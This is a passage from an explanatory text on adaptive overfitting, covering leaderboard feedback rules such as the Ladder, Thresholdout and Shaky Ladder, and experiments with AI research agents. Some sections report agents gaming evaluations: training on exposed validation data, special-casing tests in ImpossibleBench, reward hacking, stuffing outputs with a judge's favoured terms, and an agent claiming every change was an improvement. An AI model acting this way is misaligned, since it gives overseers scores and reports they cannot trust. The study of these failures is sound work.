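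## Which feedback rules come with guarantees?

The counting bound holds for any evaluator with few possible transcripts, and several published rules keep that number small by design. They all give up the accurate score that a plain leaderboard offers for every submission. Under a standard hardness assumption, no computationally efficient method can keep every score accurate for many more than n² adaptive queries on n test items.

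Blum and Hardt therefore set a more modest goal. The displayed score only has to be close to the true score of the best submission so far. They define the leaderboard error as the largest value, over the whole run, of

|best population score among submissions 1 to t − score displayed after submission t|.

### The Ladder

Their rule, the Ladder, releases a new score only when a submission beats the displayed score by more than the step size η, and rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of η. Here is a run with η = 0.01.

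| Submission | Exact score | Needed for a new release | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.712 | any score | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.718 | above 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.731 | above 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.725 | above 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.739 | above 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.744 | above 0.74 | 0.74 |

The learner gets the same answer for submissions 4 and 5, although one scored lower than submission 3 and the other scored higher. As a result, it may well discard a small but real improvement.

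To prove that the rule limits overfitting, Blum and Hardt look for the shortest description of a transcript. Most answers are repetitions, so it is enough to record when the display changed and which score appeared each time. With scores between 0 and 1, the display can change at most 1/η + 1 times. Each change takes at most log₂(2t) bits for its position and log₂(2/η) bits for the new score, and another log₂(2t) bits record how long the run has lasted. The total is at most

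B = (1/η + 2)·log₂(4t/η) bits.

At most 2ᴮ different programs could therefore reach the evaluator, whatever the learner's strategy. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, the probability that any of them scores more than ε away from its population score is at most 2ᴮ⁺¹·exp(−2ε²n). The step size adds an error of at most η, so the leaderboard error exceeds ε + η with at most that probability.

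A smaller step size η makes the displayed score more precise but allows more releases, and so more overfitting. The blog post *the ladder mechanism for ml competitions* sets these two sources of error equal, which gives 2η³n ≈ log(k/η) for k submissions and n test examples. The best step size and the leaderboard error therefore both shrink roughly as the cube root of 1/n.

For 5,000 test items, 50 submissions and a 5 per cent risk of failure, the Ladder's best step size is about 0.06, and the proof limits its leaderboard error to 18.5 percentage points. This is hardly better than the 20.7-point bound for releasing exact counts. But after 5,000 submissions, the Ladder's bound has risen only to 21.4 points, while the bound for releasing exact counts is far above 100 and so guarantees nothing.

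### Why the frequency of release matters more than decimal places

Suppose an evaluator with n = 5,000 items answers 1,000 queries and rounds every score to the nearest 1.4 points, which is about 1/√n. Each answer can take about 72 values and carries up to 6.2 bits, so the whole run reveals up to 6,200 bits.

Suppose the evaluator releases exact counts, but only when a submission beats the displayed score by 5 points. Each exact count carries up to 12.3 bits, twice as many as before. But the displayed score can change at most 21 times, so the whole transcript takes fewer than 500 bits, including the positions of the changes. The extra precision only doubles the bits per release, whereas answering every query multiplies the number of releases by almost fifty.

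Zheng simplifies the Ladder by dropping the separate margin and displaying the best score so far, rounded to a multiple of η. A new score then has to beat the display by only about half a step to change it. In the run above, the display would already change to 0.72 at submission 2 and to 0.74 at submission 5. Zheng proves a cube-root bound for this version too, and concludes that a precision of 0.1 takes about a thousand test items and a precision of 0.01 about a million. These figures leave out constants and logarithms. For a million items and 1,000 submissions, the original Ladder's proof guarantees an error of at most 3.5 points, rather than the 1 point above.

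### A step size that sets itself

An organiser has to choose η before the competition starts, when nobody knows how close the entries will be. Blum and Hardt offer a version that doesn't need η. The evaluator compares the new submission with the best earlier one item by item and computes s, the standard deviation of the differences in their losses. It releases a new score only if the improvement exceeds s/√n, about one standard error. It rounds that score to the nearest multiple of 1/n.

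Suppose one version of the database program passes 712 of 1,000 tests and the next passes 731, a gain of 1.9 points. If the new version fixes 25 failing tests and breaks 6, the two versions differ on only 31 tests, and the gain easily exceeds the required margin of 0.55 points. If the new version is a complete rewrite that fixes 210 tests and breaks 191, the required margin is 2.0 points, and the displayed score does not change. This is sensible, because a net gain of 19 among 401 changed results could easily be luck.

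Blum and Hardt call the test primarily heuristic. It corresponds to a significance level of about 0.15 and assumes that the submission doesn't depend on the hidden test. The evaluator also applies it many times without correcting for the repetition. The Ladder's proof doesn't cover this version, because no minimum step limits the number of releases.

Zheng found a way to exploit this. The attacker submits a list of guesses, half ones and half zeros, then swaps a single one with a single zero in each later submission. The attacker changes two entries because correcting only one answer improves the score by 1/n, which is exactly the required margin, so the displayed score doesn't change. Correcting two answers improves the score by 2/n, while the margin rises only to about 1.4/n. The attacker can therefore raise the displayed score two answers at a time, and each success reveals two labels.

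Both versions also assume that a participant has one account. Zheng's bound for someone with M accounts is of order (M log k / n)^(1/3). A participant who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, as on an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt suggest running one copy of the Ladder for each rank instead of each team. Every submission, whichever account it comes from, then has to beat the displayed scores in rank order.

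### The Ladder under attack and in a real competition

Blum and Hardt also ran their boosting attack against the version of the Ladder without a fixed step, with 4,000 labels on the public leaderboard. They strengthened the attack by voting only with the lists that had set a new record, since the other lists had given them no information.

Each record makes the next one harder to set, so k lists produce only about log k records. The Ladder's error stayed within the amount by which the best of k random lists would deviate by chance. For 500 lists and 4,000 labels, that amount is about 2.4 points, while the vote gains about 8 points under Kaggle's rule.

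The other experiment tested whether the Ladder distorts the rankings in an honest competition. Kaggle supplied the files from its Photo Quality Prediction contest, in which 200 teams had made 1,830 submissions. The public leaderboard used 3,600 test samples and the private one 8,400. Blum and Hardt replayed the 1,785 submissions they could process and recomputed both rankings with the Ladder. Among the top ten, the sixth and eighth places swapped on the private leaderboard, and the fifth to seventh places changed order on the public one.

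Differences of this size mean little. When Blum and Hardt compared the top public submission with each of the next nine on the private data, only two of the nine differed significantly from it after correction for multiple tests. The replay is good evidence that the Ladder can rank real entries about as well as Kaggle did, but it doesn't show that the Ladder prevents overfitting in practice, because this contest showed little overfitting under Kaggle's own scoring. The teams also chose their submissions in response to Kaggle's scores, and they might have worked differently with the Ladder's sparser feedback.

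### One bit and a limit on improvements

Bertran and colleagues' one-bit ladder reports only whether a submission beats the best so far, by any margin. For the six scores in the run above, it would report an improvement every time except the fourth.

The guarantee depends on two limits that the evaluator fixes in advance: the number of queries T and the number of improvements K. The run ends when the learner reaches either. A learner at its j-th improvement has seen j answers of "improved", and only their positions can vary. The first submission always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to compare it with. The other j − 1 improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining T − 1 queries, so the number of possible transcripts is at most

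N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1),

the number of ways to choose j − 1 positions out of T − 1.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the j-th best model's validation score is then within

ε_j = √(ln(2N_j/δ_j) / 2n)

of its population score, for all the improvements at once. The δ_j are shares of the total risk δ.

Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 queries and seven improvements, with 5,000 validation examples and a total risk of 5 per cent. If the risk is split equally among the seven improvements, the bound for the first model is 2.4 percentage points, because it has only one possible transcript. By the seventh improvement there are C(49, 6), or about 14 million, possible transcripts, and the bound is 4.7 points. Counting all sequences of fifty bits gave 6.2 points, and only for the final submission. The new bounds are tighter because few improvements are allowed. With a limit of 25, the last bound would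 again be 6.2 points. For classification, they also use a sharper inequality than Hoeffding's, which can narrow the intervals by up to about half when accuracy is far from 50 per cent.

In the coin-toss example, the limit of seven improvements would stop the honest learner after about sixteen submissions, with a score of about 52.5 per cent, because its first list and six lucky revisions would each count as an improvement. The same limit could end a productive run early because, without a step size, a gain of one test item counts as much as a gain of ten points.

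### Checking claims against a holdout set

A leaderboard is useful for someone who wants the best program, but an analyst may want to check many separate findings, most of which are probably sound. Dwork and colleagues designed two rules for the second case.

SparseValidate accepts any yes-or-no question about the holdout data. A question can involve a whole procedure, such as fitting a model to the holdout set and checking whether its parameters resemble those from the training set. The analyst phrases each question so that "yes" means the finding has failed. The evaluator stops after m questions or after B failures, whichever comes first.

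The counting argument is the same as for the one-bit ladder. A thousand answers could form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ transcripts, but only about 8 × 10¹² of these (43 bits) contain at most five failures. Suppose the analyst asks each time whether a program's score on 5,000 holdout items is more than 6 points below a claimed score, and all the claims are true. For a program fixed in advance, the probability of a false alarm is at most e⁻³⁶ (about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶). Multiplying this by the number of transcripts gives 0.2 per cent, so even the thousandth check, which the analyst chooses after seeing all the earlier answers, is very reliable.

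When a finding fails, SparseValidate reports only the failure, while Thresholdout supplies a better figure. The analyst submits a quantity to estimate, such as a program's accuracy, and the evaluator averages it over the training set, which the analyst can see, and over the holdout set. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold T plus some random noise, the evaluator returns the training average. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with noise, draws new noise for the threshold and deducts one from the budget B. In this run T is 0.04.

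| Query | Training average | Holdout average | Threshold with noise | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.045 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.038 | 0.783 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.047 | 0.84 |

Only the answer to query 2 contains a number from the holdout set. The answer to query 3 is 4 points higher than the holdout value, but the analyst never finds out because the rule corrects only errors larger than the threshold.

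The guarantee comes from differential privacy. With suitable settings, every answer is within τ of the population value until the budget runs out, provided that n is at least of order (ln m / τ²)·√B, ignoring a small logarithmic factor. The number of queries m can grow exponentially with n as long as B grows more slowly than n², so an analyst whose findings mostly hold up can keep asking almost indefinitely.

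The theorem's constants are large. Its conditions require about 17 million holdout items to answer 1,000 queries within 10 points, with a budget of ten failures and a 5 per cent risk. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they used weaker ones in their own experiment.

That experiment had 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50 per cent accuracy on new data. The simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. It then combined up to 500 of them by a weighted vote. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63 per cent on both the training and holdout sets.

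A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks by luck. Their holdout correlations average about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.015, and adding up these small advantages gives an accuracy of 63.3 per cent.

When the analyst could access the holdout set only through Thresholdout, with T set to 0.04, the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 percentage points. In another version of the experiment, 20 of the attributes were in fact weakly related to the label. The analyst still found a good classifier, so in this case Thresholdout prevented overfitting without hiding the real pattern.

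### Adding noise to the Ladder

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes an attacker that can keep setting records on the Ladder if it already knows the answers to an easy part of the test. At first it gets most of these wrong on purpose to keep its score low. For each new list of random guesses on the hard part, it corrects a few more easy answers at a time until the displayed score changes. It then subtracts the easy answers' contribution from that score to get the score of its random guesses.

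If the leaderboard error is α, the attacker can extract roughly 1/α scores this way before the easy answers run out. Voting with k random lists overfits by about √(k/n). With k = 1/α, α must be at least of order √(1/(αn)), and therefore at least of order n^(−1/3).

The argument applies to any leaderboard that Hardt calls faithful, meaning that each new score it releases is probably within 1/(2√n) of the exact one, or 0.7 percentage points for 5,000 items. Hardt counts both of the Ladder's original versions as faithful, so only a different rule, not a better proof, could improve on their cube-root rate.

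Hardt's alternative, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise to the submission's score before the comparison, to the bar that the score has to clear, and to the number it displays. The noise on the bar stays the same until the next release. In the following run, the step size is again 0.01 and the noise stays below a quarter of a step, as it almost always does with Hardt's settings.

| Submission | Exact score | Score with noise | Bar with noise | Displayed score |
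|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.011 | 0.714 |
| 2 | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.714 |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.730 | 0.723 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.725 | 0.726 | 0.740 | 0.729 |
| 5 | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.749 | 0.740 |

Noise helps submission 5 pass the threshold, and the displayed score contains separate noise. The attacker can't average out the noise by resubmitting the same program, because a program that has just set the record will rarely beat it by a full step.

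Hardt's proof uses differential privacy instead of counting transcripts. If each release has privacy loss ε, the total loss over B releases grows as ε√B, which allows overfitting of the same order. A step size of λ permits at most about 1/λ releases, so the overfitting is of order ε/√λ. This level of privacy requires noise of about 1/(εn), and the step has to be somewhat larger than the noise. Leaving out logarithms, setting λ = 1/(εn) and equating the step size λ with the overfitting ε/√λ gives λ = n^(−2/5). The leaderboard error therefore shrinks as n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−0.33).

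Hardt simulated the voting attack with noise added to each reported score and varied the number of queries. Noise about three times as large as the chance variation in a random list's score neutralised most of the attack. With that much noise, each list's vote helps the attacker about a third as much, so the same result takes ten times as many lists. On 1,000 coin tosses, the score from a vote of 500 lists (with the below-half lists reversed) would fall from 71 to 57 per cent. The noise would have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, which an honest participant would certainly notice on such a small test.

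### How the rates compare

The table gives the order of each rule's error, without constant factors. For the Ladder and its relatives, this is the leaderboard error; for the one-bit ladder, the gap between the best model's validation score and its population score; and for Thresholdout, the error in any one answer. The last column shows how much larger the test has to be to halve the error, ignoring logarithms and holding everything else fixed.

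| Rule | Order of the error | Growth in test size that halves it |
|---|---|---|
| Score for every submission, k submissions | at least √(k/n) | 4 times |
| Ladder | (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) | 8 times |
| Zheng's Ladder, M accounts | (M log k / n)^(1/3) | 8 times |
| One-bit ladder, j-th improvement in T queries | √(j log T / n) | 4 times |
| Thresholdout, m queries, budget B | B^(1/4)·√(log m / n) | 4 times |
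| Shaky Ladder | (log k)^(2/5)·(log kn)^(1/5) / n^(2/5) | about 5.7 times |
| Any faithful leaderboard, about n^(2/3) queries | at least n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| Any leaderboard at all | at least √(log k / n) | 4 times |

On a test of realistic size, the constants in the error bounds matter more than the exponents. For a million items, 1,000 submissions and a 5 per cent risk, working through Hardt's proof gives an error bound of about 44 points for the Shaky Ladder, compared with 3.5 for the original Ladder. The Shaky Ladder's better exponent would make up for this only on tests far larger than any in use. Hardt notes that he chose the settings to prove the theorem and that they may not suit practical use, and his simulations suggest that less noise would be enough. An organiser who wants protection from the voting attack has some reason to add noise, but the original Ladder has the stronger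 proven guarantee at realistic test sizes.

The one-bit ladder has the smallest proven error for a short run. With 5,000 items and 50 queries, its proven error is 4.7 points, compared with 18.5 for the Ladder. It also shrinks as 1/√n, the best rate a leaderboard can have. This doesn't contradict Hardt's result for faithful leaderboards, because the one-bit ladder displays no scores and stops after a fixed number of improvements. The Ladder must keep reporting progress as long as the learner makes any.

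In 2017 Hardt conjectured that a leaderboard without such a limit could also reach an error of order 1/√n. He showed that this would be hard to prove, because any leaderboard with a better rate than the Shaky Ladder's could also be used to answer general adaptive questions about a data set, by the same trick of shifting each question until the display changes. Its answers would be more accurate than those of the best methods then known, which researchers had been unable to improve on for some years. A proof that no method can answer general questions as accurately as the conjecture implies would refute it.

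## How much does coarse feedback change in practice?

The guarantees for coarse feedback hold even for the worst possible learner, but most real learners overfit far less. Bertran and colleagues compared AI research agents that received full scores with agents that received one bit per query. Both groups built about equally good models, and neither visibly overfitted. In ordinary use, the one-bit rule made it possible to prove that the scores were reliable, but it did not measurably reduce overfitting.

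### One bit against a full score

Each agent was an instance of Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, working through the coding tool Claude Code. It received a task description and starter code, then repeatedly edited a training script, trained a model and submitted it. The eight tasks included predicting income from census records, recognising photographs and training a small language model. The prompt was neutral and asked the agent to try a range of approaches and choose between them using the metric.

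Bertran and colleagues divided each task's data into three parts. The agents trained on the first part and queried the second, the validation set, for feedback. They received no feedback from the third, the holdout set, so a validation score well above the holdout score would reveal overfitting.

They ran each task three times with full scores and three times with the one-bit ladder. On all eight tasks, the one-bit agents did as well as or slightly better than the full-score agents on the holdout data. Three runs per task are too few to show that one-bit feedback is better, but a large drop in performance would probably have been visible.

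The table applies the ladder's proof to the five classification tasks, with limits of 50 queries and seven improvements. The last column gives the distance from the final model's score to the farther end of its 95 per cent interval, using the sharper of the two inequalities that Bertran and colleagues use.

| Task | Validation examples | Final accuracy | Certified margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census records | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.2 points |
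| Synthetic gene-expression data | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.1 points |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 20,000 | 94.3% | 1.0 point |
| ImageNet photographs | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 categories) | 5,000 | 93.9% | 2.5 points |

The observed gaps between validation and holdout scores ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points, all within the certified margins. The largest gap may still include some real overfitting, because chance alone typically separates a finished model's two scores by half a point or less on these tasks.

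One bit was probably enough because most of the useful changes were large. On the gene-expression task, the first model in the full-score condition was right on 57.3 per cent of the holdout examples, and the one-bit agents ended at 74.9 per cent. If the six later improvements account for a rise of that size, each added about three points on average. With 20,000 validation examples, sampling error shifts the difference between two scores by about half a point at most, so the answer "improved" would rarely be wrong. Bertran and colleagues similarly suggest that the agents often chose between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

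### Agents with full scores did not overfit either

Bertran and colleagues let the agents with full scores run for up to several hundred iterations. On all eight tasks, the agents' validation and holdout scores stayed close throughout.

The advantage of one-bit answers was therefore a tighter guarantee on the final score. For CIFAR-10, the one-bit ladder guaranteed the score to within 2.5 points, while the counting bound for fifty scores with four decimal places is 21.5 points, which is too loose to be of much use. An organiser with no second holdout set could rely on the 2.5-point guarantee. An organiser who has one can measure the gap directly, as Bertran and colleagues did, and needs the guarantee less.

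The absence of overfitting is more surprising on the smaller tasks than on the larger ones. On 5,000 two-way labels, the voting attack with 300 random submissions would gain about 8 points, so a learner that made full use of its scores could have visibly overfit on the smaller tasks. On the 50,000 census records, the same attack would gain only about 2.5 points, and validation sets that large would have kept overfitting small under almost any feedback rule. The experiment also limited each training run on a graphics processor to between five and ten minutes, which restricted how complex the models could become.

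In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) found the same stability over much longer searches. Their agents entered 30 past Kaggle competitions and worked for up to 72 hours on eight graphics processors. Earlier research agents had often got worse on the test data as the search went on, which their developers blamed on overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced the problem by letting agents choose their own validation data and report their own scores. The agents' average position on the human leaderboards fell from the 56.8th percentile after 24 hours to the 56.3rd after 72.

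They then fixed the validation data in advance, hid its labels and had a separate program compute the scores. The average rose from the 71.8th percentile after 24 hours to the 76.0th after 72, although the agents still received numerical scores. The researchers also chose the final submission using a second hidden set that played no part in the search. This worked hardly any better than choosing with the set that had guided the search, so the comparison showed little sign of overfitting.

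Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise caused the earlier decline. Some submissions had won through a lucky split of the data, and others through bugs that inflated their scores. The new arrangement changed several things at once, so the gain cannot be attributed to hiding the labels alone. The researchers also warn that true overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

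*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) measured a related gap, between the submission that an agent's own validation score favoured and the one that scored best on the hidden test. Depending on how the agents searched, the favoured submission fell 1.9 to 6.8 percentile points short of the best one. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because luck also contributes to the best test score.

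The largest shortfall came from agents that started each attempt with no information from earlier ones, so coarser feedback between attempts could not have reduced it. The smallest shortfall came from a single long session. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the agent in that session kept reusing the same validation procedure, which made its scores easier to compare. In both studies, keeping the evaluation consistent seems to have mattered more than making it coarse.

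### Compressing a strategy and reproducing it

Bertran and colleagues also tested their explanation for the lack of overfitting, that successful strategies can be described in a few words. They gave the agent's logs and best training script to a second agent, which wrote a summary of at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In up to four rounds of checking, one further agent compared the summary with the code and another tried to write a program from it. They then gave a new agent the final summary and the training data, but no validation data, no evaluator to query and none of the first agent's code, and told it not to tune anything. One 63-token summary for CIFAR-10 gave the layer sizes of a simple image network, its dropout rate and its optimiser settings.

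The researchers repeated this for 41 checkpoints, each marking a new best score by the first agent. The fresh agent's model came close enough to the original in 38 cases with 32 tokens, and also in 38 with 64 tokens. The three failures were two ImageNet checkpoints and one for CIFAR-10, where the short summary omitted details that mattered.

To test whether a fresh agent could succeed through its general knowledge of machine learning alone, Bertran and colleagues left the summary blank on six tasks. The resulting models were about as good as the first agent's first attempt and never came close to its later ones. For the language model, they also shortened the summary step by step. Performance held steady down to 16 tokens, then fell sharply at eight, which left no room for the batch size and two details of the network's design.

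The criterion for "close enough" was fairly lenient. A checkpoint passed if its original validation score was at most 5 per cent better, in relative terms, than the fresh agent's. For example, a model with 94 per cent accuracy would pass if the reproduction reached 89.6 per cent. The test can therefore miss overfitting of one or two percentage points, about the size of the gaps that the one-bit ladder certifies.

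The summaries also give a much weaker guarantee than the ladder. With 100,000 possible tokens, a 32-token text can carry more than 500 bits, which makes the counting bound for 5,000 validation examples nearly 20 points. Most of those texts would be gibberish, so the real information content is smaller, but nobody has yet found a suitable way to measure it. The bound also applies only to the fresh agent's model. For the original model, a successful reproduction is only evidence that the strategy was simple.

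### Agents that could read the validation data

If this explanation is right, gains that come from quirks of the validation set should disappear when the results are reproduced. Bertran and colleagues tested this by making overfitting easy. They put the validation examples and labels in the agents' workspace and told the agents their sole objective was to maximise the validation score. On five tasks they also shrank the validation set (for CIFAR-10, from 5,000 images to 200), and on two of these they added wrong labels that a model could memorise to raise its score.

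The agents soon trained on the validation data. Some mixed it into the training set, and others fine-tuned a finished model on it. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 per cent better than the holdout score in relative terms.

The researchers then applied the reproduction test with summaries of 128 tokens. A summary could include an instruction to train on the validation data, but the fresh agent did not have that data. Its models' scores tracked the original holdout scores rather than the inflated validation scores. The test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

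| Checkpoint | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation score more than 10 per cent better | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Gap of 10 per cent or less | 6 | 58 | 64 |

This makes the method useful for auditing an agent that may have had access it shouldn't have had. It needs only a second agent and the training data, not a fresh test set. But the evidence covers only crude exploitation. A checkpoint with a relative gap of 8 per cent counted as honest, and agents that memorise labels leave much larger traces than agents that slowly accumulate lucky changes.

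The experiment also did not test one-bit feedback under pressure, because it compared one-bit and full scores only under the neutral prompt. Every exploit required reading the validation data directly, so an agent without that access could not have used any of them, whichever kind of score it received.

### A pilot with sign-only feedback

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, made a similar comparison on a smaller scale. Their agent edited the sign-up pages of a website, and a program simulated the visitors and counted how many signed up. After each of six changes, the evaluator kept the new version only if the count had risen; otherwise it restored the old one. With full feedback, the agent learned the new count and how much it had changed. With sign-only feedback, it learned only whether the evaluator had accepted the change.

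Starting from about 33 sign-ups, the three runs with full feedback ended at 130, 117 and 92, a mean of 113. The three sign-only runs ended at 122, 104 and 104, a mean of 110. The share of changes that failed to raise the count was also similar, at 56 per cent with full feedback and 50 per cent with only the sign.

With so few runs, the standard error of the difference between the means is about 13 sign-ups, so the data are compatible with a true difference of 20 sign-ups in either direction. Park and Choi don't claim that the numbers made no difference. They used one agent model and one task, and they call their paper a preliminary draft. In all their main conditions, the agent's first change brought a real gain, which left less for detailed feedback to add.

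The pilot also measured only output. Within a run, the simulator drew the same random visitors after every change, and Park and Choi did not test the finished pages on new visitors. The result supports the finding that one bit of feedback can guide an agent well, but it provides no evidence on whether one bit reduces overfitting.

In their experiment, the choice of evaluator made a larger difference than the amount of detail in the feedback. When the agent itself decided which changes to keep, the mean final count was 76.7. It described every change as an improvement, although more than half left the count unchanged or lowered it. When the judge was a stronger language model that could read the pages but not the count, the mean was 86.7.

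### The record of reused benchmarks

People reused machine learning benchmarks for years before agents did, and researchers have checked whether this led to overfitting. Bertran and colleagues recount that Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in 2019 by following the original procedures. Existing models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but models that had done better on the old test sets also tended to do better on the new ones. If years of trial and error had merely fitted models to the old images, the latest gains should have largely vanished on the new ones. The drop therefore probably had another cause, such as slightly harder images.

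The study of more than a hundred Kaggle contests, also from 2019, compared the public leaderboards with the final rankings. Entrants who had overfitted to the public scores should have fallen in the final rankings, but the researchers found little evidence that this happened on a large scale.

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which can all be true together:

- Competing models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models differ in correctness on only 200 of 5,000 test items. Chance then typically shifts the difference between their scores by about 0.3 points, compared with 0.9 for two unrelated models that are each right 70 per cent of the time. Similar models therefore give a learner fewer lucky differences to select.
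- A test with many categories is harder to overfit than one with two, as Feldman and colleagues showed.
- People may use only part of the feedback they receive. Zrnic and Hardt (2019) studied analysts who rely mostly on recent results or stay close to an initial guess, and who therefore adapt less than the worst case allows.
- Successful strategies may be short, which is the explanation that Bertran and colleagues tested. It goes back to a proposal by Arora and Zhang (2021), who suggested measuring overfitting by how much one would have to tell an expert who knew the field but had learned nothing from the test set.

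The worst-case calculations are correct, but they assume a learner that tries many unrelated submissions and remembers every answer. An agent that tries a standard network, then a larger one, then a different optimiser behaves very differently.

Other evidence is less reassuring. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) studied automated searches for hyperparameters, the settings that someone chooses before training, such as the learning rate. A search program tries many combinations and keeps the one with the best validation score. The paper calls the resulting overfitting "overtuning". According to Bertran and colleagues, Schneider and colleagues' large reanalysis of earlier searches found that overtuning was common and usually mild, but that in some cases the chosen settings did worse on new data than the defaults or the first settings tried.

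This is compatible with the findings on agents, because a hyperparameter search often compares settings whose true differences are small, which gives luck more influence on the winner. Cawley and Talbot warned in 2010 that this kind of overfitting can be as large as the differences between learning methods that researchers want to measure. Coarse feedback with a step size should help most in these searches, because it would treat nearly equal settings as equal.

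A different problem arises when participants can choose which results to publish. The website Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that the site let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest measured score would average about two standard errors above their true level.

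A company could make that selection even if it produced all the versions before seeing any scores, as in the example of choosing the best of many lists of coin-toss guesses. One-bit answers on the private tests would reduce this selection only if the company couldn't see the scores before deciding what to publish. It would be simpler to count every private test as a submission, since the size of the error depends on the number of tests.

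### Under pressure to game the score

None of these studies shows how much coarse feedback helps when a learner is trying hard to exploit the evaluator. A brief search found no experiment that varied how detailed the feedback to such learners was and compared how much they overfitted or cheated. Three studies come close, but each varies something other than the level of detail.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. For example, a specification might say that a function should return 4, while the test expected 5. Agents had instructions to follow the specification, so they could pass the tests only by cheating.

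Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, because an agent is unlikely to guess a wrong answer it has never seen. It also lowered the agents' success on the original, solvable tasks. That success recovered when agents could see the tests but not edit them, though they could still cheat by writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

Zhong and colleagues also compared a single submission with repeated submissions, where the agent learned which tests had failed. Averaged over all the models, repeated submissions raised success on the original tasks from 80 to 83 per cent and cheating on the impossible ones by a similar amount, from 33 to 38 per cent. They suggest that agents may be more likely to cheat after honest attempts have failed. If so, an agent that received only "fail" each time might also become more likely to cheat, even though it learned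 less about the tests.

Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap between agents' scores on visible and hidden tests during the search. More steps did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases grew. This is a reason to limit the number of rounds, but the agents could always read the visible tests, so the result doesn't show what a single bit of feedback would have changed.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters so that its outputs earn higher scores. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes training a model for empathetic conversation, with a reward model that estimated the probability that each reply was better than a reference answer. *Echo-N1* compared this kind of continuous score with a discrete one. With one of the reward models tested, the discrete reward gave better results and delayed the start of reward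 hacking. The paper suggests that a clear verdict is harder to exploit than a finely graded score because a small change in a reply no longer earns a small extra reward.

The discrete reward delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it, and the result comes from a single project. A limit on the total number of bits, as in the counting argument, is unlikely to explain the delay. Reinforcement learning usually involves many thousands of scored replies, so even one bit for each would give the learner far more information than the fifty answers in the agent experiments. The delay probably came from the shape of the reward instead.

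## What leaks besides the score?

A one-bit verdict protects a test only if the learner has no other source of information about it, and often it has several. The evaluator's answers may reveal more than its designer intended, and the learner may also find information elsewhere, such as in a file it can read. The table lists the main sources for the agent that writes a database and is evaluated on 1,000 hidden tests.

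| Route | What the agent can find out |
|---|---|
| Result of each test | Which of the 1,000 tests its program fails |
| Error text | The request in a failed test and the rows it should return |
| A judge's written reasons | Which features and phrases this judge rewards |
| Confidence values | Whether a change brought the program closer to acceptance |
| Response time | How many tests ran before the first failure |
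| Readable files | Possibly every test and its correct result |
| Memory of earlier runs | The answers that earlier versions of the agent received |
| Other accounts or agents | The answers that any of them received |
| Pretraining | Tests or solutions that were public before the run began |

### Error messages and written reasons

Error messages from failed tests usually show the expected result, because that helps programmers find the bug. If the agent sees one failed test per query, it can collect fifty correct results in fifty queries and copy them into its program as special cases. This can raise its score on these 1,000 tests by up to 5 percentage points, but doesn't improve its score on new ones.

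*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily language models follow such messages. After each attempt, the model saw one failing test with its expected value, but the researchers had added some tests with wrong expected values. In one example, a program passed every correct test, including 16 hidden ones, and failed only the two wrong ones. After seeing one of the wrong tests, the model rewrote the program to satisfy it, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests. Both open-weight and proprietary models sometimes abandoned correct programs in this way. A bare "fail" might also have led the model to change its program, but the model could not have learned from it which wrong answer to produce.

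A judge's comments can reveal what it rewards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems for reviewing contracts and code in which one language model, the optimiser, rewrites an agent's instructions and another judges the results. One judge compared the agent's explanations with a reference explanation and gave heavy weight to certain terms. The optimiser detected this and instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a standard preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, although the agent had become no more precise at finding defects.

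In the same work, a reviewing model explained why it rejected a proposed change, and the optimiser could try up to three times with access to the earlier objections. Wahi points out that a change accepted on the third attempt may be better or may only suit the reviewer better. Six changes that the reviewer approved made the results worse, and one of them cut a pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. These figures don't separate first drafts from revised ones, so they don't show whether the explanations caused the worse results.

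### Confidence values and the security record

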